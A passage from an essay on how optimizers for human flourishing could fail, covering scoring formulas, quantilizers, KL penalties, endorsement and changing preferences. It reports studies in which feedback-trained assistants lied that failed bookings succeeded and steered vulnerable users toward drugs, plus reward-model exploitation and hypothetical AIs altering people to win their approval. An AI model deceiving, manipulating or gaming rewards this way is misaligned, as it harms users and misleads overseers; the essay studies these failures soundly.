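A life with no growth has a higher sum than the even life in the last row, but it scores zero on the other three measures. The product and the geometric mean always rank lives in the same order, but the geometric mean is easier to read because it stays on the original scale of 0 to 10.

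Ranking lives by their lowest score puts the even life first because it ignores everything above that score. That is right for goods that are useless without each other. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* gives the economists' example of left and right shoes, where extra right shoes are worth almost nothing without more left ones. But this ranking seems too strict for a life. If a woman's growth stays at 6 while her novelty rises from 6 to 9, she has probably gained something, even though her lowest score hasn't changed.

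Multiplying scores also requires each scale to have a true zero. Suppose one life scores 1 and 9 on two goods and another scores 3 and 4. Their products are 9 and 12, so the second life ranks higher. If both scales started at 10 instead of 0, the products would be 11 × 19 = 209 and 13 × 14 = 182, and the first would rank higher. Zero hours of company is easy to define, but it is much less clear what would count as zero growth.

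Multiplication resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's idea, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called such wholes organic unities. One of his examples is the enjoyment of something beautiful. He thought that awareness by itself has little value, as does a beautiful object that nobody perceives, but that a person's awareness of the object can be very good.

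A product captures part of this, since the whole is worth nothing when either factor is missing. But Moore held that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the values of its parts, and a product is a regular formula. A product also depends only on the amount of each good. Suppose one woman spends an evening learning a piano piece that is new to her, hard, and good for her playing. Another gets novelty from a slideshow, challenge from holding up a heavy rock, and growth from a vocabulary app. If they score the same on each good, their products are the same too, although the piano evening seems better. Limited time does favor the piano somewhat, because each hour there counts towards all three goods, but the optimizer would drop the piano as soon as it found something that scored higher.

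### A benchmark that multiplies

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, used the geometric mean to score language models. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark asks 1,229 questions about seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A model gets three scores in each dimension:

- the share of factual questions it answers correctly;
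- how well its advice on that dimension supports flourishing, as rated by other language models;
- how well its advice on the other dimensions does, whenever a judge finds that advice relevant to this one.

The geometric mean of these three gives the score for the dimension, and the geometric mean of the seven dimensions gives the overall score.

None of the 28 models reached 90, a threshold that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 68 and Grok 3 at 67. The average was 60. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

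Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't hide weakness in another, but it had less effect than they hoped. The scores for o3 ranged from 43 on faith to 88 on finances, and their geometric mean was less than two points below their ordinary average of 73. A score near zero would have made a much larger difference. If o3 had scored 5 on faith, its ordinary average would have been 68 and its geometric mean 53.

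The choice of dimensions made a bigger difference. Six of them come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regarded a religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, citing Barna Group research that links faith and active church membership to flourishing. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored 78.

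Six points hardly matter on a benchmark, but if an optimizer applied the same formula to people's lives, a contented atheist who scored zero on faith would score zero overall, however well the rest of her life was going. The optimizer would prioritize getting her to pray over improving her health. A mistaken item on the list wastes some resources when designers add up goods, but it can reduce a good life's score to zero when they multiply them. So multiplication suits only goods that nobody can do without, and people disagree about which goods those are.

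The scores are also proxies. The factual questions on character are multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 9% of them right, yet its advice on character scored 82 out of 100. The two scores measure different things, and neither measures whether people who took the advice lived better.

### The goods outside the product

Maximizing a product of several goods protects only the goods included in it. Suppose the woman with 16 waking hours splits them equally among novelty, challenge, growth, company and rest, so that each gets 3.2 hours. The product of her hours of novelty, challenge and growth is then about 33. An optimizer that maximizes this product will give each of the three 5 hours and 20 minutes, which raises the product to about 152 but leaves her no time for company or rest.

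The designers could add company and rest to the product, but the optimizer would then take the time from something else they hadn't listed. Even a complete list might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose values almost match those of the people they serve. It defines an agent's values as catastrophic if pursuing them hard enough, by any method, brings people close to the worst possible result.

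One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the four possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | People's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about only one outcome, but that is enough to make it cause the crash. More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong rating can make an agent catastrophic in any finite world where people rate some outcomes above others but none as perfect. With 20 switches there are over a million outcomes, so testers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. Cross and colleagues find that no such test is strict enough in a continuous world. They also give a condition under which an objective can be catastrophic even though it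 responds to everything people care about.

These worst-case results show that a catastrophic near-copy of human values exists, not that training is likely to produce it. An agent that wrongly gave 0.8 to the outcome people rate at 0.7 would still send both trains straight. But the results make it harder to believe that a designer who had listed every good would be safe.

Multiplying the scores helps most against one of the three failures, a life with only one thing in it. The optimizer can't fill a whole day with static, because challenge and growth would then be zero, and so would the product. It can still fill a third of the day with static and another third with pointless obstacles, if those count as novelty and challenge. Multiplying doesn't stop expansion, because a 10% rise in any score raises the product by 10%. Once novelty and challenge have used up the hours in the day, an optimizer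 that measures growth by wealth can raise the product only by making people richer, so it will do that forever. Using the lowest score instead of the product avoids this as long as one of the other scores has a ceiling, because raising growth above the lowest score adds nothing.

### Enough of each

Designers could instead set a target range for each good and penalize the optimizer for going below or above it. The human body regulates its temperature this way, by shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat, which biologists call homeostasis. Pihlakas and colleagues recommend it for AI because too much of such a good is harmful even when judged by that good alone, and because an optimizer that has reached the range has less incentive to do anything extreme.

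A theorem by Cross and colleagues supports this. If people rate many outcomes as perfect, an agent's values are catastrophic only if it is wrong about all of those outcomes and at least one bad one. If people rate 200 of 1,000 possible outcomes as perfect, that takes at least 201 errors instead of one. The theorem assumes that people use at least three different ratings. So an optimizer is safer when it serves people who would be fully satisfied with many different lives. Designers can't get this benefit by declaring every decent life perfect, because the theorem depends on what people actually value.

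A target is useful only if the system keeps to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so. Each model controlled simple simulations by typing numbers, and saw its rewards and the full history of the run. It played each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run.

In the easiest version of the homeostasis test, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. At every step the quantity changed by a random whole number between −5 and 3, falling by 1 on average, and the model could add as much as it liked. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, so it lost 110 points for being 11 units too high. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

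Both models did much worse with two independent quantities. They systematically pushed one quantity far above its target, and one model sometimes added more at each step than at the step before. In some runs a model stopped correcting the other quantity and let it drift.

Another simulation had no upper target. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, which began at 110 and 120. Each extra unit earned fewer points as a total grew, and the model paid a penalty if the totals drifted apart. If it put everything into the smaller total for all 100 steps, on the last step it would gain about 0.9 points and lose nearly 500 to the penalty. Yet both models often favored one total and neglected the other. An explicit hint to keep the totals balanced helped a lot, although some runs still failed.

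The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before they went wrong, and according to Pihlakas and colleagues they usually didn't recover. One suggested explanation is that a model starts copying its own recent moves. That would explain why it kept adding to a quantity that was already too high, but it doesn't explain as easily why the amounts grew. Another is that developers train models on rewards that are added together, so the models learn to sacrifice one goal for another.

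The tests used two small models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures partly by reading the logs, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The models lost points by ignoring their targets, and a competent optimizer with the same rewards would have kept to them, so the failures aren't evidence against using targets. They do show that writing a sensible target into the instructions doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it for long.

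### Enough of what?

Even if the optimizer keeps to its targets, they only limit how much noise and pointless hardship a person has to put up with, without excluding either. A target of two hours of novelty a day rules out 16 hours of static, but two hours of static would meet it. Similarly, two hours in front of a bolted office door would meet a target for challenge.

Targets can prevent only one of the failures, endless expansion, and only if designers set them for a level rather than a growth rate. Even 2% growth a year compounds, so designers would have to specify how much skill or wealth is enough.

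Even then, an optimizer might keep going. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might use more and more resources to check. An optimizer with a target for novelty could similarly control a woman's surroundings ever more tightly, in case an unplanned encounter pushed her over the limit. A wider target range would reduce this incentive, as would a cap on the resources the optimizer may use for checking.

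The upper limit would also restrict people who want more of a good than most. A violinist who practices eight hours a day has too much challenge by most standards, and an optimizer that applied an average person's range to her would cut her practice short. Designers could give each person a separate range, but they would then have to find out what each person's range is.

### Picking at random from the best tenth

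Designers can limit how hard the optimizer searches for a high score instead of changing the objective. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor. The notice illustrates the problem with an AI told to make money on the stock market, where nothing in its goal discourages it from causing a crash.

Taylor's alternative to a maximizer is a quantilizer. It starts with the things that people would ordinarily do, each with the probability that they would do it. It ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its ordinary probability. This can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If harm is never negative, it follows that

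expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × ordinary expected harm

Suppose *q* is 0.1, and people are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for a day. One plan causes 5,000 units of harm and the others cause none. An ordinary choice has an expected harm of 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most novel plans. If the harmful plan is one of them, the expected harm is 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50, which is ten times the ordinary level. If the harmful plan is the most novel, a maximizer always chooses it and causes 5,000 units of harm.

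The guarantee applies to every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of, so quantilizers do well on one half of the test for constraints. They do badly on the other half, because the method isn't derived from what makes novelty good and would work the same way if the goal were making paperclips.

How much a quantilizer protects the designers depends on what people ordinarily do. Hardly anyone plans a day of static, so a quantilizer would almost never choose one. Harsh training is more common. If one coach in a hundred humiliates his pupils, and the quantilizer picks from the most difficult tenth of coaching plans, up to one in ten of its picks could include humiliation. Expansion would slow, since the quantilizer has to choose from ordinary plans, but growth would still compound if it picked from the best tenth of plans for growth every year.

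Making repeated choices weakens the guarantee in another way. Suppose a disaster needs three particular choices in a row. If the quantilizer makes each choice separately, each can become ten times as likely, so the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. Designers could avoid this by having the quantilizer rank complete plans for a year or a lifetime, but the risk over that period could still be up to ten times the ordinary risk.

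This caution can also make the best new experiences unlikely. If people would think of a wonderful plan only once in a million tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 100,000. To make the plan a likely choice, the designers would have to set *q* near one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times the ordinary harm.

### When the average hides the exception

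Companies that train language models often use a related restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give answers that score well with a reward model, which other training has taught to predict people's preferences. To stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the scores, developers penalize it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of

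ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

over the answers that the new model gives. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, while a KL penalty limits only the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the model gives one absurd reply 1% of the time, up from once in a million, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates that reply by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10. Now suppose the 1% goes instead to an even stranger reply, which the model used to give once in a trillion times, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. The divergence is then about 0.22, and the average score rises by 10,000.

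Errors that grow this fast as answers get rarer are called heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models can score as high as you like while being no more useful than the original. Developers would see a huge improvement in the score and could wrongly conclude that the model had improved. Such a model need not do harm, since 99% of its answers in the example are the same as before. When errors are light-tailed, such large mistakes are too rare to be worth the penalty, and the best models become more useful as developers relax it.

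Kwa and colleagues measured some reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, which is encouraging for the models of that time. They warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future rewards could have them. A novelty score based on surprise seems likely to have them, because a minute of static could receive over a million bits.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could give the one-in-a-million reply at most once in 100,000 times, so it would resist this trick. Cross and colleagues likewise take their results as a reason to use designs like quantilizers instead of relying entirely on training before deployment. But their theorems describe what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, so a designer can't use them to determine how much optimization is safe.

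### Choosing the rules and then leaving people alone

In his essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests limiting what the optimizer may decide. He starts from the legal principle that judges should follow precedent. He once thought this was silly, because an engineer who had to copy earlier engineers would build worse bridges. He later saw that the point of precedent is to let people plan their lives around what they know the courts will do. The law has to be predictable enough for people to improve their own futures, but it doesn't have to make the world perfect.

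He worries about help that stops a person's choices from affecting the outcome. Suppose an AI wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000, predicts that she will earn $999,750, and gives her $250. On one view she made 99.975% of the money herself, but on another she made no difference, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. The table shows why the size of the gift is a poor guide to how much her choices mattered.

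| What the AI does | She ends up with, if she works | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up any shortfall below $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives her $250 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

If the AI gives her a flat million dollars, she gets far more help than if it makes up the shortfall, but every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. Yudkowsky prefers this kind of help, though he admits it is odd to care how an AI arrived at a gift of $250. A commenter suggested more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard. That seems right, and designers could also test for it.

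Yudkowsky also says that people may stop trying when they count on being rescued, as some heirs to large trust funds do. His proposed solution, later the thirteenth law of fun, is to choose rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and then not to interfere. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their airplane, he observes, because everyone knows that gravity makes no exceptions. The *31 Laws of Fun* give the example of putting dangerous options behind locks, with harder locks for greater dangers. Someone who can build a gun from scratch will know what it does, so no guardian has to watch her.

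One difficulty is that an optimizer could plan people's lives just by choosing the laws, if it could predict what everyone would do under each possible set. But a short set of laws that applies equally to everyone can't contain separate plans for eight billion people. The optimizer could steer society as a whole, and perhaps a few individuals, but most people's lives would depend on details it couldn't adjust.

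That protection disappears if the rules are long. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems fail his standard, because no one can know all the regulations. He proposed in the comments that the whole law should be short enough for one person to read in a month. One commenter thought a good tax code would fit on about a page, and another answered that a single popular American tax credit takes several pages, not counting the definition of income. A third objected that rules for a better world may have to be so complicated that they amount to an intelligence, and that people might find it easier to live with one that seemed like a person. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is complicated, because they reason in similar ways. That works for human judges, but it is less reassuring if the rules are written by something much cleverer than the people who live under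 them.

Stable rules guard fairly well against random noise, since people can't plan in a world that changes at random. They also stop the optimizer from singling out one woman and bolting her door. They don't exclude hardship that is the same for everyone. A desert with one well has stable, understandable rules, and an optimizer that scored rulebooks by how much challenge they produced might choose it. Stable rules also don't prevent expansion, because rules that reward whoever grows fastest can be simple and fair, and people would then do the expanding themselves. Yudkowsky relies on a good initial choice of rules, so the designers still have to say what makes a set of rules good.

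He presents the idea cautiously, as a minimum that any better proposal should match, unless the idea has some terrible flaw he hasn't noticed. Its most obvious drawback is that nobody steps in when the rules turn out to be wrong. If a child falls ill with a disease the designers didn't anticipate, an optimizer that keeps to the rules will let her die. The designers could allow it to amend the rules in such cases, but then parents would have a reason to start praying to it.

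## Would requiring people's own agreement prevent the failures?

Rules can be stable even if nobody living under them wants them. Designers could try to prevent this by letting people judge for themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the principle that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person judges it worthwhile. Philosophers usually call this the endorsement constraint. In one of his examples, a misanthrope who thinks other people's love is worthless gains little from it. Endorsing something is different from wanting or enjoying it. A smoker may want a cigarette and enjoy it while thinking smoking adds nothing to his life.

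An optimizer that needed people's agreement would get no credit for filling a woman's days with static, because she thinks static is worthless. Nor would it get credit for bolting her office door, or for making her outgrow chess while she was happy with her present strength. This one condition covers imposed noise, hardship and expansion, as well as cases nobody has named. It follows from the plausible idea that novelty, challenge and growth are good because they matter to the people who have them. Suits's requirement that players accept their obstacles applies much the same idea to games.

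Withholding credit for an outcome doesn't prohibit it, though. If half a town wants endless expansion and half doesn't, the optimizer gets credit for the first half and loses nothing for the second, so it expands. To prevent that, designers would have to let people veto projects that affect them, and would also have to decide how many objections are enough to stop one.

### Goods that people don't recognize

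According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold an objective account of what is good for people, which historically was based on the development of human nature. They can object that some goods benefit people who don't recognize them. Suppose a girl grows up believing that women shouldn't do mathematics. She proves an important theorem to win a bet with her brother, and for the rest of her life regards it as a waste of time. A perfectionist can say that the proof made her life better. Dworkin has to say that it didn't, which is hard to believe.

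A defender could fall back on the view that endorsement makes a good thing better but isn't necessary. That view is more sensible in the case of the theorem, but it also allows an optimizer to impose anything that scores high enough without endorsement.

Hurka, among others, argues that mild coercion can improve people's lives, for instance by closing off a few trivial or harmful options so that they choose better ones. This works only if the coercer knows which options are better, and the designers of an optimizer mostly don't. If the designers accept the endorsement constraint, people will miss some goods they don't recognize, but the designers' mistakes about what is good will do less damage.

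### Asking before and asking after

Dworkin allowed some exceptions. For example, parents who make a child practise music may improve her life if she later agrees that it was worth it. He required the pressure to be brief and limited, and the later approval to be genuine, not the result of hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), a critique of Dworkin, calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary. Designers need something like them because an optimizer that gets credit for later approval can manufacture it, though the limits may look arbitrary when the coercion comes from a parent or a legislature.

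Suppose an optimizer is told to maximize challenge, and its plan is for a woman to haul stones up a hill for twelve hours a day. She would refuse, so it alters her brain until she considers hauling stones the most worthwhile thing she could do. She now endorses her life wholeheartedly, as Peer endorsed his table legs. The endorsement constraint protects her only if the designers ask for her agreement before the alteration.

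If an optimizer needed a person's consent before altering her, she could stop the alteration by refusing. But requiring prior consent would also block changes that people are later glad of, since many alcoholics refuse treatment at first. People can also agree in advance to a change they will hate, because they are guessing what life will be like after it.

If they ask afterwards, she says yes, so the constraint doesn't protect her. Later approval is useful only if nobody has tampered with the person giving it.

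They could instead ask what she would say if she knew everything about the altered life, including how happy it would make her, but had not been altered. She would probably still refuse, while an equally well-informed alcoholic might accept treatment. This gives the best answers in both cases. But this version of her doesn't exist, so somebody has to predict what she would say and decide which facts she would need. She may be unable to learn some of those facts without being altered, since she might have to love hauling stones to know what loving it is like. And if the optimizer makes the prediction, it can manufacture her agreement by skewing the prediction instead.

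The timing of endorsement matters even without an optimizer. A monk who loses his faith after forty years in a monastery may decide he wasted those years, although he endorsed each one at the time. The endorsement constraint doesn't specify which of his judgments counts.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. A standard reward function gives each event a fixed score. In their version, the score also depends on the person's state of mind θ, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Write *R*(*e*, θ) for the score that someone in state θ gives to event *e*. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so designers have to choose whose scores to add up. Over *H* steps, they could use

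- her state of mind at the start: Σ *R*(*e*_t, θ_0)
- her state of mind at each step: Σ *R*(*e*_t, θ_t)
- her state of mind at the end: Σ *R*(*e*_t, θ_H)

The table applies these and five other options to three weeks of hauling stones. The figures follow an example in which an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The woman rates a week of hauling at −100 before the alteration and +100 after it, and she rates a week without hauling at 0 both before and after. She lives through the first week as her old self, and that week's hauling alters her only at the end.

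| Whose judgment counts | Score for three weeks of hauling | Main cost of the option |
|---|---|---|
| The woman at the start | −300 | Can lock in her first preferences |
| The woman in each week | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Can reward altering her |
| The woman at the end | 300 | Gives even more reason to alter her |
| The woman as she would have become without the AI | −300 | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
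| The woman in each week, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Ruled out | Often permits only inaction |
| The woman this week, ignoring the future | −100 for the first week | Misses harm that comes later |
| One self that the designers choose | −300 or 300 | They have to choose the right self |
| Every self she could become, each with a veto | Ruled out | Often permits only inaction |

Going by the judgment she has when the AI starts work protects her only if she hasn't been altered yet. If she has already been altered to love hauling stones, the AI would go by her altered judgment. It would then have a reason to alter her again if she began to recover.

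Honouring someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike it if he became one. An AI that counted only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

The week-by-week rule always counts the person living through the week, which makes it look more respectful, but it can still favour altering her. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two states of mind, where the change can't be reversed. They prove that if the altered person can be more satisfied on average than the unaltered one ever could be, the rule always favours the change once the AI plans far enough ahead. Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later,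 which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

The veto for every self is one of their own proposals. A plan is acceptable only if, for every state of mind θ that she could reach,

expected score under the plan ≥ expected score if the AI does nothing

Among acceptable plans, the AI then picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This would permit a change that all her selves welcome, but a single dissenting self can block a plan, even if that self exists only because of a change nobody would want.

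No formula of this kind can distinguish good influence from bad using the numbers alone. If the task were running instead of hauling stones, and a woman hated it for a week before coming to love it, every figure in the table would stay the same, but many people would be glad that someone had got her started. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, and conclude that designers will have to accept either a very cautious AI or some contestable judgments about which influence is legitimate. They haven't ruled out a better ninth option. But they assume that the AI already has every self's score for everything, so the difficulty would remain even with perfect information about people's preferences.

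### What systems learn from approval

Developers can easily collect approval by letting users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when such ratings are its reward. Other language models played the users.

In one setting the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool didn't work. Users gave low ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them their bookings had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

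In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs, as they might with a therapist. A minority gave higher ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. When the researchers had such a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

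No real people took part, and the researchers gave the vulnerable users traits such as gullibility, though the effect appeared even when the model wasn't told about these traits directly. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiments show that a system trained on approval can learn to exploit the people whose approval is easiest to win, but not how often this happens in practice.

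In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems among real users of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for the risk of giving users false beliefs, replacing their value judgments with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

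Signs that the risk had become real were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. They also warn against treating the figures as precise. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels.

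They then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had visibly adopted false beliefs. So checking for later approval did catch harm that people noticed, but people who come to believe something false usually don't notice it.

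People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a user might reasonably be grateful for firm advice. Companies also don't train models only on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, which is better than increasing it but doesn't protect users.

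### When the offer does the harm

An optimizer can harm someone by making an honest offer, even if it leaves the choice to them. Yudkowsky argues this in two Fun Theory essays, *Harmful Options* and *Devil's Offers*, which he condenses in *31 Laws of Fun*. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so someone who can pick only one of several very different options tends to dwell on the ones she gave up. People also make certain mistakes predictably, so being able to say no doesn't protect them much.

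The danger is greatest when agreeing once is irreversible, as it might be with an extremely addictive drug or a perfectly realistic virtual world. Suppose a woman has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting such an offer on any given day. If the optimizer makes the offer every day, there is about a 97% chance that she will accept within ten years. An optimizer that needs her agreement therefore has a reason to keep asking until it reaches a day when she is least able to refuse.

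She could decide in advance which offers she is willing to hear, but that brings back the problem of timing. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her some. The assistant can't obey one request without overruling the other. A cooling-off period might be a reasonable compromise for fast food, but it would help less with an offer that is tempting every day.

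### People who don't want surprises

People differ in what harms them, so if designers remove an option for everyone, they may remove it for people it wouldn't harm. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) writes that she wouldn't want to live under many of Yudkowsky's laws. She responds with only a scream to the ninth, which says that people shouldn't know exactly what improvements the future holds, so that these come as pleasant surprises.

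In the discussion below the post, she agrees with a commenter's ranking of her preferences, from best to worst: expected blueberries, unexpected blueberries, an expected lack of blueberries, and an unexpected lack. So she can enjoy a surprise, but she would enjoy the same thing more if she expected it. Other people would rank unexpected blueberries first. They can't give informed consent to a particular surprise without spoiling it, though they could agree in advance to surprises of a certain kind.

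Alicorn also objects to the law that people should do more for themselves, which Yudkowsky illustrates with ancestors who whittled their own flutes. She might want to play the flute now and leave whittling one until her seventeenth century of life. She thinks making things for one another and specializing are good too. If an AI could easily help her but held back for the sake of her character, she would resent it as she resented busywork at school. Unless designers deceive people about how their world works, everyone who can't have something will know that somebody decided to forbid it. She also writes that she has "never yet sincerely overestimated human heterogeneity".

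Her examples are mostly about herself, but one person is enough to refute a law meant to suit everybody. They also support asking people individually. One commenter suggested a world where people are free to do anything except physically harm others or damage their property. Another replied that this would probably make a lot of people unhappy, and asked what to do about those who enjoy hurting others emotionally.

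### What people would want if they knew more

The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied to Alicorn that designers should program an AI with a way of working out what the rules ought to be, rather than a list of such laws. Yudkowsky had proposed one such method in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes would then agree.

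Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects his wish better than giving him box A. The proposal extends this to all of humanity and to much larger errors. He wanted the AI to require much stronger agreement to impose something people couldn't understand than to stop something they would regret.

This resembles asking the informed and unaffected woman, and it gives a good answer about hauling stones if the AI begins with the woman as she was before the alteration. If it begins with her afterward, she may wish to be someone who loves hauling stones even more. The designers would have to decide which influences to undo first, and everyone's values come partly from parents, advertisers and luck.

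The result of the extrapolation might also depend on the order in which it adds knowledge, because someone who reads a persuasive philosopher first may judge every later book differently. Nobody knows how much people's wishes would agree after the extrapolation. If they agreed on very little, the AI would have almost nothing to act on, and if it settled the disagreements by majority, people like Alicorn could lose out. Someone also has to choose whose wishes to include, such as those of children or people not yet born, before the extrapolation can settle anything.

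Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with the options that rely on one chosen self. They point out that people may be unable to become the self they aspire to. Derek's case also applies, because satisfying an idealized self could mean turning the actual person into someone who hates the result.

Checking the answer would also be difficult. If an AI reported that a wiser humanity would want everyone to haul stones, people who rejected the report would be relying on their present judgment, which the extrapolation was supposed to improve on. But if they had to accept it, an optimizer that controlled the extrapolation could justify almost anything.

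## Could a model trained on human judgment replace the list?

If a machine could learn from ordinary human judgments which lives are good, nobody would have to extrapolate humanity's wishes. Language models are trained on more of these judgments than any person could read, in novels, obituaries, advice columns and arguments about films. Instead of trying to define novelty, challenge and growth, designers could use such a model as a learned judge, which scores every plan that an optimizer proposes.

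### Faces and nostrils

Katja Grace argued for learned values in 2019. People who think value is fragile usually imagine someone writing a description of a good future and forgetting to include boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from many pictures of faces rarely makes that kind of mistake. Its idea of a face is slightly off but would still meet most people's standards. She guesses that errors in learned values would similarly do much less harm than a gap in a written list.

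Grace also doubts that small errors would become permanent. Many companies, political processes and people already have aims that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. She thinks that unless an AI takes over suddenly, the outcome depends on how quickly people correct its errors compared with how quickly it gains influence. This is more reassuring about an optimizer that bolts office doors, because people will complain, than about one that alters people until they have no complaints.

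Matthew Barnett went further in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often illustrated the danger of AI with stories about wishes. In one, a man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its center, and the genie throws her out of it. Barnett argues that GPT-4, the leading language model when he wrote, generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested.

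Barnett argues that because GPT-4 states its verdicts openly, a designer could treat a successor as an adequate "human value function" and connect it to an optimizer. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, and designers couldn't then use its understanding. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

A model trained on human judgment would handle many of the cases that a written list misses. It would almost certainly reject a day of static, two invented permits for every step of opening a café, or burning down a novelist's house for the sake of his novel, without anyone having to forbid each one. But it can't learn an answer that people haven't settled on. If an optimizer proposes replacing middle-aged people with newborns who learn faster, the model has to judge whether creating a happy person makes up for losing one, and intelligent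 people disagree about that in its training text.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that values contain a great deal of detail, all of which has to get into what the AI pursues, not just into what it can predict. He wrote that better prediction helps with this only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

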